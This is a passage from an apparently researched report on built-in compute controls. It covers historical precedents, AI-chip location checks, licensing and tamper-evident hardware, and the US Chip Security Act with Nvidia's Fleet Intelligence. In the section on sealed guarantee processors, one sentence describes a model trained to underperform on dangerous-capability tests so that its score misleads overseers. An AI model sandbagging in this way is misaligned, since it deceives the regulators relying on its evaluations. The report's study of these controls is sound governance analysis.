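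The detector's effect on counterfeiting is uncertain. Digitally made notes rose from under 1% of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 to about 52% in 2005, according to the US government's fact sheet *Counterfeit Deterrence*. In fiscal 2013 they made up nearly 60% of the value of counterfeit money recovered, according to Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014). The detector clearly didn't stop people from forging money at home. But good printers became cheap over the same years, and the rise might have been steeper without the detector.

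The euro figures look more favourable. Police and banks removed about 307,000 counterfeits in the first half of 2004, when 9 billion notes were in circulation, or roughly 68 per million over a full year. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 14 per million. But the ECB has also introduced notes that are harder to forge since 2013, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the built-in rules.

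### How far to trust five cases

Because these five cases are varied, they cannot show how often built-in controls succeed. Historians are likely to record a control that caused a public row, as the interlock did, but uneventful failures tend to be forgotten. Secret controls may never become public. The yellow dots are well known only because campaigners decoded some of them and obtained official documents.

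With only five cases, it is also easy to find a pattern in hindsight. CALEA and the banknote controls came into wide use and lasted, while the other three did not. A yes-or-no feature that was unrelated to this outcome, and equally likely to be present or absent in each case, would still separate the two groups perfectly one time in sixteen (2 of the 32 possible combinations). With four such features to choose from, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 23%, and with ten it is about 48%.

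Case histories are more reliable on narrower points. One case, the V-chip, is enough to disprove the idea that people will use a control once it is installed. Dates can rule out simple explanations, as with the three years between Blaze's discovery and the end of key escrow. A case can also contain something close to an experiment, such as the comparison between 1973 and 1974 cars.

### What separates the cases

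| Control | Who had to build it | Who bore the inconvenience | Did users want it? | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | All car makers, by law | Every driver, on every trip | Mostly not | Nobody |
| V-chip | All television makers, by law | Parents who set it up | A minority did | Nobody |
| Clipper chip | AT&T at first, then the computer industry, by persuasion | Buyers, who had to trust the government with their keys | Hardly anyone did | Anyone who obtained the keys |
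| CALEA | Telephone companies and their suppliers, by law | Telephone companies | Nobody asked them | Intruders |
| Banknote detectors and dots | Copier makers and some software companies, by agreement | The few people who copied banknotes | Most never knew | Police, who could use the dots to trace other documents |

The number of manufacturers mattered less where the law compelled all of them. Car and television makers installed the required devices on schedule, which supports Lessig's view that governments can reach millions of people through a few firms. Without compulsion, it mattered whether the firms that agreed also controlled the alternatives. One trade association could speak for nearly every maker of colour copiers, so a customer who disliked the dots had few alternatives. AT&T agreed to sell Clipper telephones, but buyers could still choose other encryption or none.

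Inconvenience explains the later stages better, because a control that ordinary users never notice doesn't need their support. The interlock bothered every driver every day, and a driver could disable it with a pair of pliers. Photoshop's users were angry too, but most of them would never open a picture of a banknote, and Adobe kept the detector. CALEA mainly burdened companies, which could lobby about the cost but had to comply.

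This is also a reason to be suspicious of such controls. If they spread easily because few people know about them, their rapid spread doesn't show that people would have agreed to them. The dots are a good example of the hidden politics Winner had in mind. Central banks had justified them only as a defence against counterfeiting, but by 2007 Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more requests to trace documents than to trace forged euros.

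Who else will want a control seems to depend on what it collects. The interlock, the V-chip and the banknote detector block something and keep no record, so a spy or a police force has little to gain from them. The dots, the escrowed keys and the wiretap functions give somebody information or access, and are equally useful to anyone else who gets hold of them.

A location check on AI chips would resemble several of these controls. Honest operators would hardly notice it, as with the banknote detector, and a few chip designers could install it nearly everywhere. But it would record who has computing power and where, which makes it closer to the printer dots. Foreign customers might also distrust it, as they did key escrow, and whether they could refuse it would depend on how good competing chips were.

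## Engineering studies of what AI chips could enforce

The older controls mostly had to contend with drivers, parents and amateur forgers, but a control on AI chips may have to contend with companies or states that have their own laboratories. Engineers have therefore concentrated on what a chip could still prove or block when its owner is working against it. The simplest designs only show roughly where a chip is, while the most ambitious would check what it is computing.

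### Locating a chip by its reply time

In a location check by timed replies, the signal travels to the chip and back at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds sets this limit:

maximum distance in km = 200 × *t* / 2

Each millisecond therefore adds 100 kilometres to the radius of the circle in which the chip must lie. (Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier who wanted to allow for radio links would add 150.)

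Suppose a licensed site is 100 kilometres from a landmark. Its reply would take 1 millisecond over a straight fibre, but indirect cables and processing raise this to 4 milliseconds, and the verifier accepts replies of up to 6 milliseconds to avoid false alarms. Passing the check therefore proves only that the chip is within 600 kilometres of the landmark. A circle of that radius around Kuala Lumpur excludes all of mainland China, but one around Hanoi would include part of southern China, so the verifier would need a tighter limit or more landmarks there.

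*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, raises this looseness as an objection to timed replies. Each reply passes through the host computer's operating system, its network card and the public internet, which all add unpredictable delays. The objection is good against relying on a single reply, but weaker if the verifier sends a hundred challenges and keeps the fastest reply. That removes most of the random delay, but not the constant delay from indirect cable routes.

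The verifier has to trust the chip's key and the landmarks, but not the owner, who could remove an ordinary monitoring program. The check also seems cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an IAPS estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Paying people to investigate failures would cost extra. Avellar includes the method among those a government could introduce in about a year, because advanced chips already contain the necessary keys and manufacturers could add the rest in a firmware update.

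### Chips that need permission to run

A location check leaves a smuggled chip working, but a chip that needs a current licence would stop once its licence expired. Engineers call this offline licensing. The owner can load the licence from a memory stick, so the chip does not need a live connection to the authoriser, such as a regulator.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains why permission has to run out. Nobody can reliably send a "stop" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection, so the chip has to stop unless somebody tells it to continue. Instead of an expiry date, which needs a trustworthy clock, Petrie's design uses a counter:

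1. The chip generates a long random number, and its owner sends this to the authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice.

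Some existing chips could get offline licensing through a firmware update. They would need secure boot, which makes a chip accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and rollback protection, which stops the owner from going back to an older version. A RAND report that Ansari cites describes a mild form in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. The report compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee. Firmware protects fairly well against an owner who tampers with software, but less well against one who tampers with the chip itself.

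To resist physical tampering, Petrie proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block checks its own licences and controls a simple operation that the chip needs. An attacker would have to disable every block, whereas usually a single success is enough. If an attacker could disable any one block with a 99% chance of leaving the chip undamaged, the chance of disabling 1,000 blocks without damaging the chip would be 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. This assumes that each block has to be attacked separately. One flaw in a shared design could let an attacker disable them all, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs that use different kinds of cryptography.

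The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 may not be enough, because experience with payment cards suggests that protective circuits add many transistors. But even blocks four times as large would use 2% of the chip's transistors.

Reliability could be a bigger problem. The design works because one broken part can spoil a chip's results, and this is just as true when the part breaks by accident. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have a 1% chance of failing because of them. An operator with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year. (Petrie gives no failure rate, so these numbers are only illustrative.)

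An off-switch can prevent unlicensed use, but it cannot show what a licensed chip is computing. The public has to trust whoever holds the signing keys, as well as the designer and the factory, since either could leave a way around the blocks. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret private project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and has the more ambitious goal of stopping a state.

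### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The flexible hardware guarantees that Petrie and colleagues propose would check what a chip is used for. The extra processor in the sealed enclosure, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read all data entering or leaving the chip.

Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Each side's guarantee processors would count the operations their own chips contributed to a training run, exchange signed messages, and combine the counts. They would then sign a single statement that the run had stayed within the limit. The other state could verify the statement without learning the exact total, the training data or anything about the model.

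The same processor could block a large training run that several governments had not approved. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices could run them. A developer could then let foreign customers run a model on their own premises without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the chip's owner is claiming or promising. According to *Part II*, the proposal's technical companion (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a claim about past use needs only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering. A promise about future use needs an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if tampered with, because the owner could otherwise openly break the seal and carry on computing.

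Some problems would remain even if the device worked perfectly. A rule might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities as they train it and stop training if it scored too high. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the test, and the device would accurately certify a misleading score. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

Rival states would also have to trust the device, so Petrie and Aarne want an open-source design that anyone can check for backdoors. Someone would still have to confirm that the manufactured device matched the design.

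They compare four ways of adding such functions:

| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host computer | Quickest, and open to outside developers | Depends on security features already in the hardware |
| Firmware update | Reaches existing chips | Needs the manufacturer's signature, and outsiders cannot easily audit it |
| Parts added to existing chips | Needs less help from the chip designer | An attacker may find them easier to separate from the chip |
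| Parts built into new chips | Most secure | Takes years and does nothing for existing chips |

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, and suggested that it should add roughly 1–2% to costs, or 5% if regulations required it. Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had yet built this device or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. The 2027 target therefore looks unachievable, at least for the version built into new chips.

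### Evidence of tampering

Simpler devices of this kind are already common. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out that security hardware stops iPhones from installing unauthorised apps and lets Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But Google owns those chips, so it wants the check to work. The iPhone is a closer comparison because some owners would like to get around the restriction, but they have much less to gain than a company with thousands of forbidden AI chips.

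Researchers have repeatedly defeated secure hardware, including protected areas in widely sold processors. Ansari concludes that chips should be secure enough for the opponent they face rather than tamper-proof. Against companies and well-funded criminal groups, a control is adequate if getting around it costs more than obeying it. A state might spend almost any amount to get around a control, but it would struggle to alter thousands of chips without leaving traces. For states, Ansari therefore recommends making tampering detectable, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material but have no power to stop it by force.

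Inspectors can detect tampering by examining a small random sample of chips. Suppose a state has 100,000 registered chips and has secretly altered 1% of them. If inspectors examine 300 at random (0.3% of the total) and can recognise an altered chip, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. However, the state has to let them in, and they have to choose the sample themselves from a complete register. The effectiveness of tamper evidence therefore depends on inspections, so the most secure built-in mechanisms rely partly on an institutional rule.

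Inspection also helps against hidden changes made during design or manufacture that affect every chip in a production run, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with that design.

Designers also suggest layering controls, so that an owner who gets past one may still be caught by another. If a location check missed 20% of diverted chips and site visits missed 70%, the two together would miss 14%, provided the failures were unrelated. They might be related, because a smuggler with enough money to defeat the location check could probably also arrange a convincing site for the auditors.

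### Twenty mechanisms, rated by readiness

Ansari reviewed proposals published between 2022 and 2026 and merged them into twenty mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated each as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), in need of research and development, or speculative. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating. The list includes institutional rules such as inspections and export controls, so it allows some comparison between technical and institutional approaches.

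Ansari then judged how well each mechanism suited four uses:

| Use | Mechanisms that suit it best | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation within one country | Cloud providers' records, customer identification, classifying what customers run, attested workloads, licensing | Mostly deployable now or near-term |
| Agreement between two states | Location checks, remote attestation, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment | Partly in operation |
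| Treaty among many states | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, flexible guarantees, off-switches, physical inspection, controls on chipmaking equipment | Mostly in need of research |
| Self-regulation by companies | Cloud providers' records, attested workloads, control of customers' access, internal licensing | Mixed |

Ansari's main conclusion is that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are the least mature. Physical inspection is an important exception, because it suits a treaty well and Ansari rates it deployable now. None of the mechanisms in the top readiness category needs a new chip feature. They are cloud records, workload classification, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, inspections, control of cloud access, export controls, and licences based on reporting. Timed location checks rank one category lower, and off-switches rank two lower.

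This favours institutional rules, but less than it appears to, because "deployable" means only that no technology is missing. An inspection can have that rating even if no government has hired the inspectors and no rival would admit them. Ansari acknowledges that the study does not model the politics of adoption, such as who would support or oppose each mechanism. Its readiness ratings are therefore weak evidence of which kind of control would spread faster.

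Ansari also admits that the ratings are one author's judgement, without a formal survey of experts. They are not entirely consistent, so the broad ranking is more reliable than any single rating. For example, Ansari lists attested workloads among the deployable or near-term mechanisms for domestic regulation, but elsewhere rates them as needing research.

According to O'Gara and colleagues, experts in hardware security, machine learning and policy had discussed some of the same options at a workshop in August 2024. The resulting report covers four options without ranking them: verifying how developers train and run models, verifying which chips they connect, location checks, and offline licensing. It treats licensing as a measure for cases where the risks justify it. The open research problems it identifies include resistance to tampering by states, leaks of trade secrets, and the variety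 of ways developers connect their chips.

Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people wrote them. James Petrie designed the embedded off-switch and co-wrote both the flexible-guarantee reports and the workshop report. Onni Aarne co-wrote the flexible-guarantee reports and the IAPS paper on location checks. Ansari draws heavily on all these proposals except the workshop report. The authors acknowledge the weaknesses of their designs, but an independent team's attempt to break a finished device would provide much better evidence.

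Even a successful test of that kind would not show whether a chip designer will agree to include the circuit, how many foreign customers will buy other chips because of it, or how often staff will ignore its alarms. Engineers cannot calculate these things as they can the space a circuit needs or the distance a signal can travel. The teachers' cameras and the nurses' time clocks in Rajasthan were similar devices, and nobody could have predicted from their specifications that one scheme would last and the other would collapse.

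### Chips sold before the rule

The faster the world's AI computing power grows, the sooner a control mandated in new chips would cover most of it. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year and every old chip keeps working, chips sold before the mandate would supply 1/2.5, or 40%, of the total after one year and 16% after two.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is growth in sales, and total computing power can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, old chips would supply 33% of it after one year and 11% after two.

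The two estimates can be combined. Call the total at the end of 2024 one unit. It tripled in 2025, so sales that year came to two units. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, and a mandate takes effect at the end of 2026, the result is:

| Year | Sold during the year | Total at the end of the year | Share from chips sold before the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 | 8 | 100% |
| 2027 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 39% |
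| 2028 | 31.25 | 51.75 | 15% |

These shares are almost the same as in the simple calculation, but they depend heavily on continued growth. If sales stayed at the 2026 level of five units a year, old chips would still supply 62% of computing power after one year and 44% after two.

A falling share can be falsely reassuring because the number of old chips has not fallen. The 15% in 2028 is the same eight units that existed when the mandate began. If they were enough to train a dangerous model in 2026, they will still be enough in 2028, and better training methods may have made it possible to do more with them. The share helps in judging whether a control covers most of the industry, but it does not reliably indicate whether a determined group could find enough uncontrolled chips.

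Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Chips sold during the design period would also lack the control. If the design took three years and the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock of uncontrolled chips would be nearly 16 times its starting size by the time the first controlled chip went on sale.

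Ansari worries that governments may lose the chance to impose a design on the whole industry before then. They can do so only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari suggests that this leverage could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. If development began at the end of 2026 and took 18 months to four years, followed by four years of deployment, the work would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The dates for losing leverage are rough guesses, but on the pessimistic one even the fastest schedule would finish slightly too late.

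Firmware avoids most of this delay, which is a strong practical argument for starting with location checks. However, rollback protection stops owners from returning to old firmware but does not force them to install the new version, and smugglers presumably would not install it. The update could still narrow the search for smuggled chips. If the owners of 95,000 out of 100,000 exported chips installed it and passed the check, inspectors would have 5,000 left to look for.

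## The record of location checks on AI chips

Avellar estimates that a government could introduce timed location checks in about a year, mostly through firmware updates. Congress has spent more than about a year deciding whether to require them. Meanwhile, Nvidia wrote its own location software, offered it to customers, and then made it compulsory for some of them.

### From a bill to the defence package

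Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced a matching bill on 15 May. In August, the House bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, drafted a version for that year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). But the act was still waiting for a committee vote the following spring.

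The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The official action, reproduced on the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page, is a recorded vote of 42 to 0, and *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office, gives the same count. The official record should be more reliable than Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), which reported a voice vote that day.

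Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so legislators like to attach other measures to it. In July 2026 Beijing denounced a move to add three chip measures to the bill, including the one on location checks (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The other two would restrict sales of advanced chips and of the equipment for making them. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to all three on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) reported that his was the last approval the package needed.

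As of 5 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, but Congress had not passed the bill. No US law yet required a location check.

### How the requirement changed

The act's wording changed a good deal after Huizenga introduced it. The table compares his original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), with the version he offered for the new defence bill in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The final wording may differ again.

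| Provision | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 180 days after the act becomes law | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | A mechanism that verifies its location | A mechanism that verifies whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern |
| Is an on-site audit enough? | The definition does not mention audits | Yes, if the Commerce Department accepts it |
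| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | Commerce "may" require them |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Study within one year, after which Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Study within two years, after which Commerce may require them |

The first of the two most important changes came in July 2025, when the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline and added "periodic on-site audits or inventories" to the definition of a chip security mechanism. Chips still needed a mechanism that verified their location, so an audit was another way to find out where they were. The second change came by March 2026, when the requirement no longer mentioned location. Being able to tell whether a chip had gone to a country such as China was enough.

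Suppose a data centre in Malaysia imports 5,000 chips, and the Commerce Department accepts audits there. A contractor visits twice a year, counts the chips and signs a report. The operator has complied with the act, although no chip has ever responded to a location check from a landmark server. The audits count as a chip security mechanism under the act, but they are an institutional rule because people decide when to make each visit.

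American companies may have an even easier option. Under the June text, a company based in the United States could periodically confirm that all its chips abroad were accounted for, if Commerce was satisfied that it kept them under continuous and secure control. The amendment calls these statements "attestations". They are a company's assurances about its own inventory, unlike the cryptographically signed messages from chips that engineers also call attestations.

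Commerce could still demand timed replies where it thought the risk was high, because the amendment lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies. That would be sensible, since a large American cloud company with good records might need only an inventory, while a new reseller in a smuggling hub would need a check whose results it could not enter by hand.

The act also became less technically ambitious. The original version directed Commerce to study how to verify what a chip was computing, and how to change the way a chip worked after someone had acquired it illegally. Both study requirements had been dropped by August 2025. The June text adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. That rules out using this act to mandate the embedded off-switches that Petrie proposes, though Commerce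 keeps its powers under other laws.

Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the act passes, with two years for the study and two for the rule. Rehman assumes that pressure from industry lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, but there were also good reasons to allow alternatives. A chip in a warehouse can't respond to a location check, some countries restrict the export of data, and a law that names one technique may soon be out of date.

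### Was it easy to adopt?

Weinberg expected a technical measure to spread easily because it needs few decisions. The Chip Security Act needed the support of its sponsors, a House committee, leaders in both chambers and finally Scott, and it still needs votes in Congress and the president's signature. Once it became law, Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and issue final ones within a year. If the act becomes law at the end of December 2026 and Commerce meets its deadline, the requirement will take effect about 31 months after the bill was introduced.

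This better fits Cheng's argument that legislatures neglect controls of this kind because each part of them can provoke a different interest group. Here the interest groups got more time, more ways to comply and fewer duties. The unanimous committee vote is weaker evidence of support for built-in mechanisms than it looks, because by then a member could vote for the bill without wanting any chip to contain one.

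Audits and location checks were in the same bill, so nobody can tell whether an audit requirement alone would have passed faster. The sponsors' main selling point was also technical. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, praised the bill for "implementing location verification", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). A bill that offered only more visits might have attracted less attention.

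The delay could matter a lot because the industry is growing quickly. If sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in the second half of 2027 would provide at least three-quarters as much computing power as all the AI chips in use at the end of 2026. A 180-day deadline would have required exporters to secure their share of those chips, but the one-year deadline does not. Chips already abroad would also be exempt unless someone re-exported or transferred them.

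### Arguments about feasibility

The sponsors argue that location checks would let the United States sell more chips and lose fewer. Tom Cotton makes this case in his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*. Under a matching provision in the June text, Commerce would recommend looser export controls for countries whose chips have the mechanisms.

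The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, supports the bill through its CAIS Action Fund. The fund says companies would hold the location data, but the June text also allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip sent abroad. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it would help to verify a future treaty. It would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, as wiretap systems were to Salt Typhoon.

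The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who backs the bill, says Nvidia privately told him they were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in MIT Technology Review.

Foster has an interest in the bill, and this is an account of a private conversation. But Nvidia's software supports the account, since the company could hardly require customers to use a location tool that it thought impossible. The association might still be right about some of its smaller members, whose chips may lack the security features that Nvidia builds into its own. Even then, the objection doesn't fit the current text well, because Commerce can require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes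 law. If timed replies are not feasible, audits will be an acceptable substitute.

Nvidia's lobbying on a related bill also supports Cheng's advice to watch the companies in the middle. In 2025 the company successfully lobbied, with the White House's support, to remove the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks put the cost of the lobbying at $5 million when he questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the December 2026 hearing. This shows how much influence Nvidia has over export rules, but not how it used that influence on the Chip Security Act.

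### Backdoors and Chinese buyers

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

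A few days later, Nvidia argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, that a control hidden in hardware would help hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The company accepted optional software under the user's control, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. That position allowed for a location check that customers chose to install.

The security argument is much stronger against a kill switch than against location checks that use timed replies. Someone who stole the authority to shut chips down could stop a hospital's or bank's computers. Someone who compromised a landmark server could learn roughly where some chips were, or help a smuggler fake a location, but the chips would keep working.

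How much the accusation hurt Nvidia is unclear. In the weeks that followed, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. By December 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. It had also stopped selling the H200, a more powerful chip that Washington allows into China case by case.

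But China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and the US government has repeatedly changed what Nvidia may sell. Either could explain most of the loss. Chinese customers still spend billions on Nvidia's weaker chips, which would be odd if fear of backdoors were the main reason, unless they use those chips for less sensitive work. The regulator may have used the American bill to justify something it already wanted.

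China objected when the location check was only a proposal, so a built-in mechanism can start to reduce trust in its maker before it has caught any smugglers. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf matter more to the check's future than China does, because the act mainly concerns chips that go to such countries legally. In case those buyers turn to foreign chips, the June text would let Commerce waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers had failed to deal with the foreign competition. Key escrow had no such provision, and it collapsed largely because officials believed that foreign customers would go elsewhere.

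### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia described its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, as monitoring software that customers could choose to install, mainly to track the temperature, power use and faults of large numbers of chips. It could also show where the chips were. Nvidia said it could read this information but could not use the software to control a chip.

Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, reported that Nvidia made the tool compulsory for one group of customers on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate. Faisal explains that "neocloud" customers outside the United States will have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for US government audits. Neoclouds mainly rent out AI chips and are usually much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft.

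Nvidia went from an optional tool to a compulsory one in about a year, while Congress took eighteen months to get close to a vote. Weinberg was right in this respect, because one company could decide for a large part of the market. But Nvidia acted only after months of reports about smuggling, when a bill was close to passing and its chief executive was about to face hostile senators. The threat of a law seems to have hastened the use of a device, much as the threat of mandatory air bags seems to have hastened seat belt laws in the 1980s.

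The requirement has several gaps. It applies to neoclouds, so a chip that a reseller or a university diverts may never run the software. Nvidia, the supplier, can relax the requirement as easily as it imposed it. The owner also controls the computer that runs the software. An owner who removes the software can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, but can hide the chip's location.

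As with a firmware update, the chips that report their location leave fewer to search for. But a chip that doesn't report may be broken, unplugged, in storage or in China, so Nvidia or the government has to ask the operator about it and send someone to look if the answers are poor.

Who reads the results therefore matters. Nvidia profits from the customers it would be checking, much as the pollution auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants that paid them. Those auditors became more honest when someone other than the plants assigned and paid them. Giving US government auditors direct access to the records would help in the same way, but the conflict of interest would remain if Nvidia decided what to pass on.

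### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

The new requirement covers customers like Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company whose Indonesian subsidiary had empty server racks when police raided it. Megaspeed had kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off in June 2025.

Huang discussed the case before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with any government inquiry. He believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Jensen Huang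 said he had never given her sensitive or confidential information.

He said that Nvidia had deployed its own technology, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". He said the problem was too complex, and that industry and government would have to work together. He also listed institutional changes at Nvidia, including a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls.

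The Megaspeed case suggests that Nvidia is right to say no company can stop smuggling, although the claim also suits Nvidia because it spreads the blame. Nvidia could cut off a customer, but it couldn't enter the customer's buildings, seize anything or stop the customer from getting chips through other sellers. Scott drew a harsher conclusion in his opening statement, asking whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight".

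Fleet Intelligence might have helped in the Megaspeed case. If Megaspeed had run the software from the start and its chips had then gone to China, the chips would have reported from the wrong place or stopped reporting. Investigators would have had a date and a list of serial numbers instead of empty racks. However, after the cutoff, Megaspeed bought chips from sellers that might not have required the software. The check would also not have detected Chinese customers who rented Megaspeed's chips remotely, a problem covered by a separate rule.

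### How much smuggling there is

Huang accepted at the hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal, but his written statement gives no figures. The best estimates come from outside the company. In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Tavenner cites a more recent figure of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together.

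The two estimates are compatible if smuggling roughly doubled in 2025, but they may differ because of their methods. Documented cases account for very little of the total. If each of the nearly 400 servers that the New York Times traced held eight chips, as is common, they contained about 3,200 chips, or less than 1% of 450,000.

The estimated number of smuggled chips depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which Feldgoise puts at between 50% and 90%. Suppose investigators have good evidence of 45,000 smuggled chips. The total would be 90,000 if 50% went undetected and 450,000 if 90% did, a fivefold difference.

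### What would show that the checks work

No data yet show whether location checks reduce smuggling. Nvidia's requirement was less than a week old when Huang testified, and the Chip Security Act would not apply until late 2027. Counts of detected smuggling will also be hard to interpret, because the checks may change how much of it investigators find. If smugglers divert 1,000 chips a year and investigators find 5% of them, the official count is 50. If a location check then cuts smuggling to 600 chips and reveals half of them, the count rises sixfold to 300, even though smuggling has fallen by 40%.

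A better test would copy the Indian trials. Commerce could choose by lottery which foreign operators must do the check first, and send auditors unannounced to count the chips held by those operators and by the ones not yet required to do it. The auditors should count without using the location data, just as the researchers in Rajasthan did not rely on the teachers' own photographs.

Such a trial would be difficult because it would require so many site visits. If 2% of sites were diverting chips and the check halved that, a trial would need about 2,300 sites in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is about 4,600 visits, more than three times the number BIS made worldwide in a year for all goods. A trial among high-risk operators would need far fewer visits. If 20% of them were diverting chips and the check halved that, about 200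 sites in each group would be enough.

Researchers could collect black-market prices more cheaply. If location checks make smuggling harder, chips that have them should become more expensive in China than similar chips that don't. Comparing the two prices would largely cancel out changes that affect both, such as a rise in demand or a new Chinese competitor. Barnwal used similar evidence in a study of cooking gas in India, and found that black-market fuel became cheaper when the government withdrew its control. The price gap would show only that smugglers found the checked chips harder to get or less useful, so researchers would still need some audits to find out how many chips were getting through.

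## Controls at cloud providers and model APIs

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not that a company in Shanghai is renting it. The data-centre operator is better placed to find that out because it has account and payment records. A company that sells access to a model through an API can also read the requests its customers send.

### What a provider can see and do

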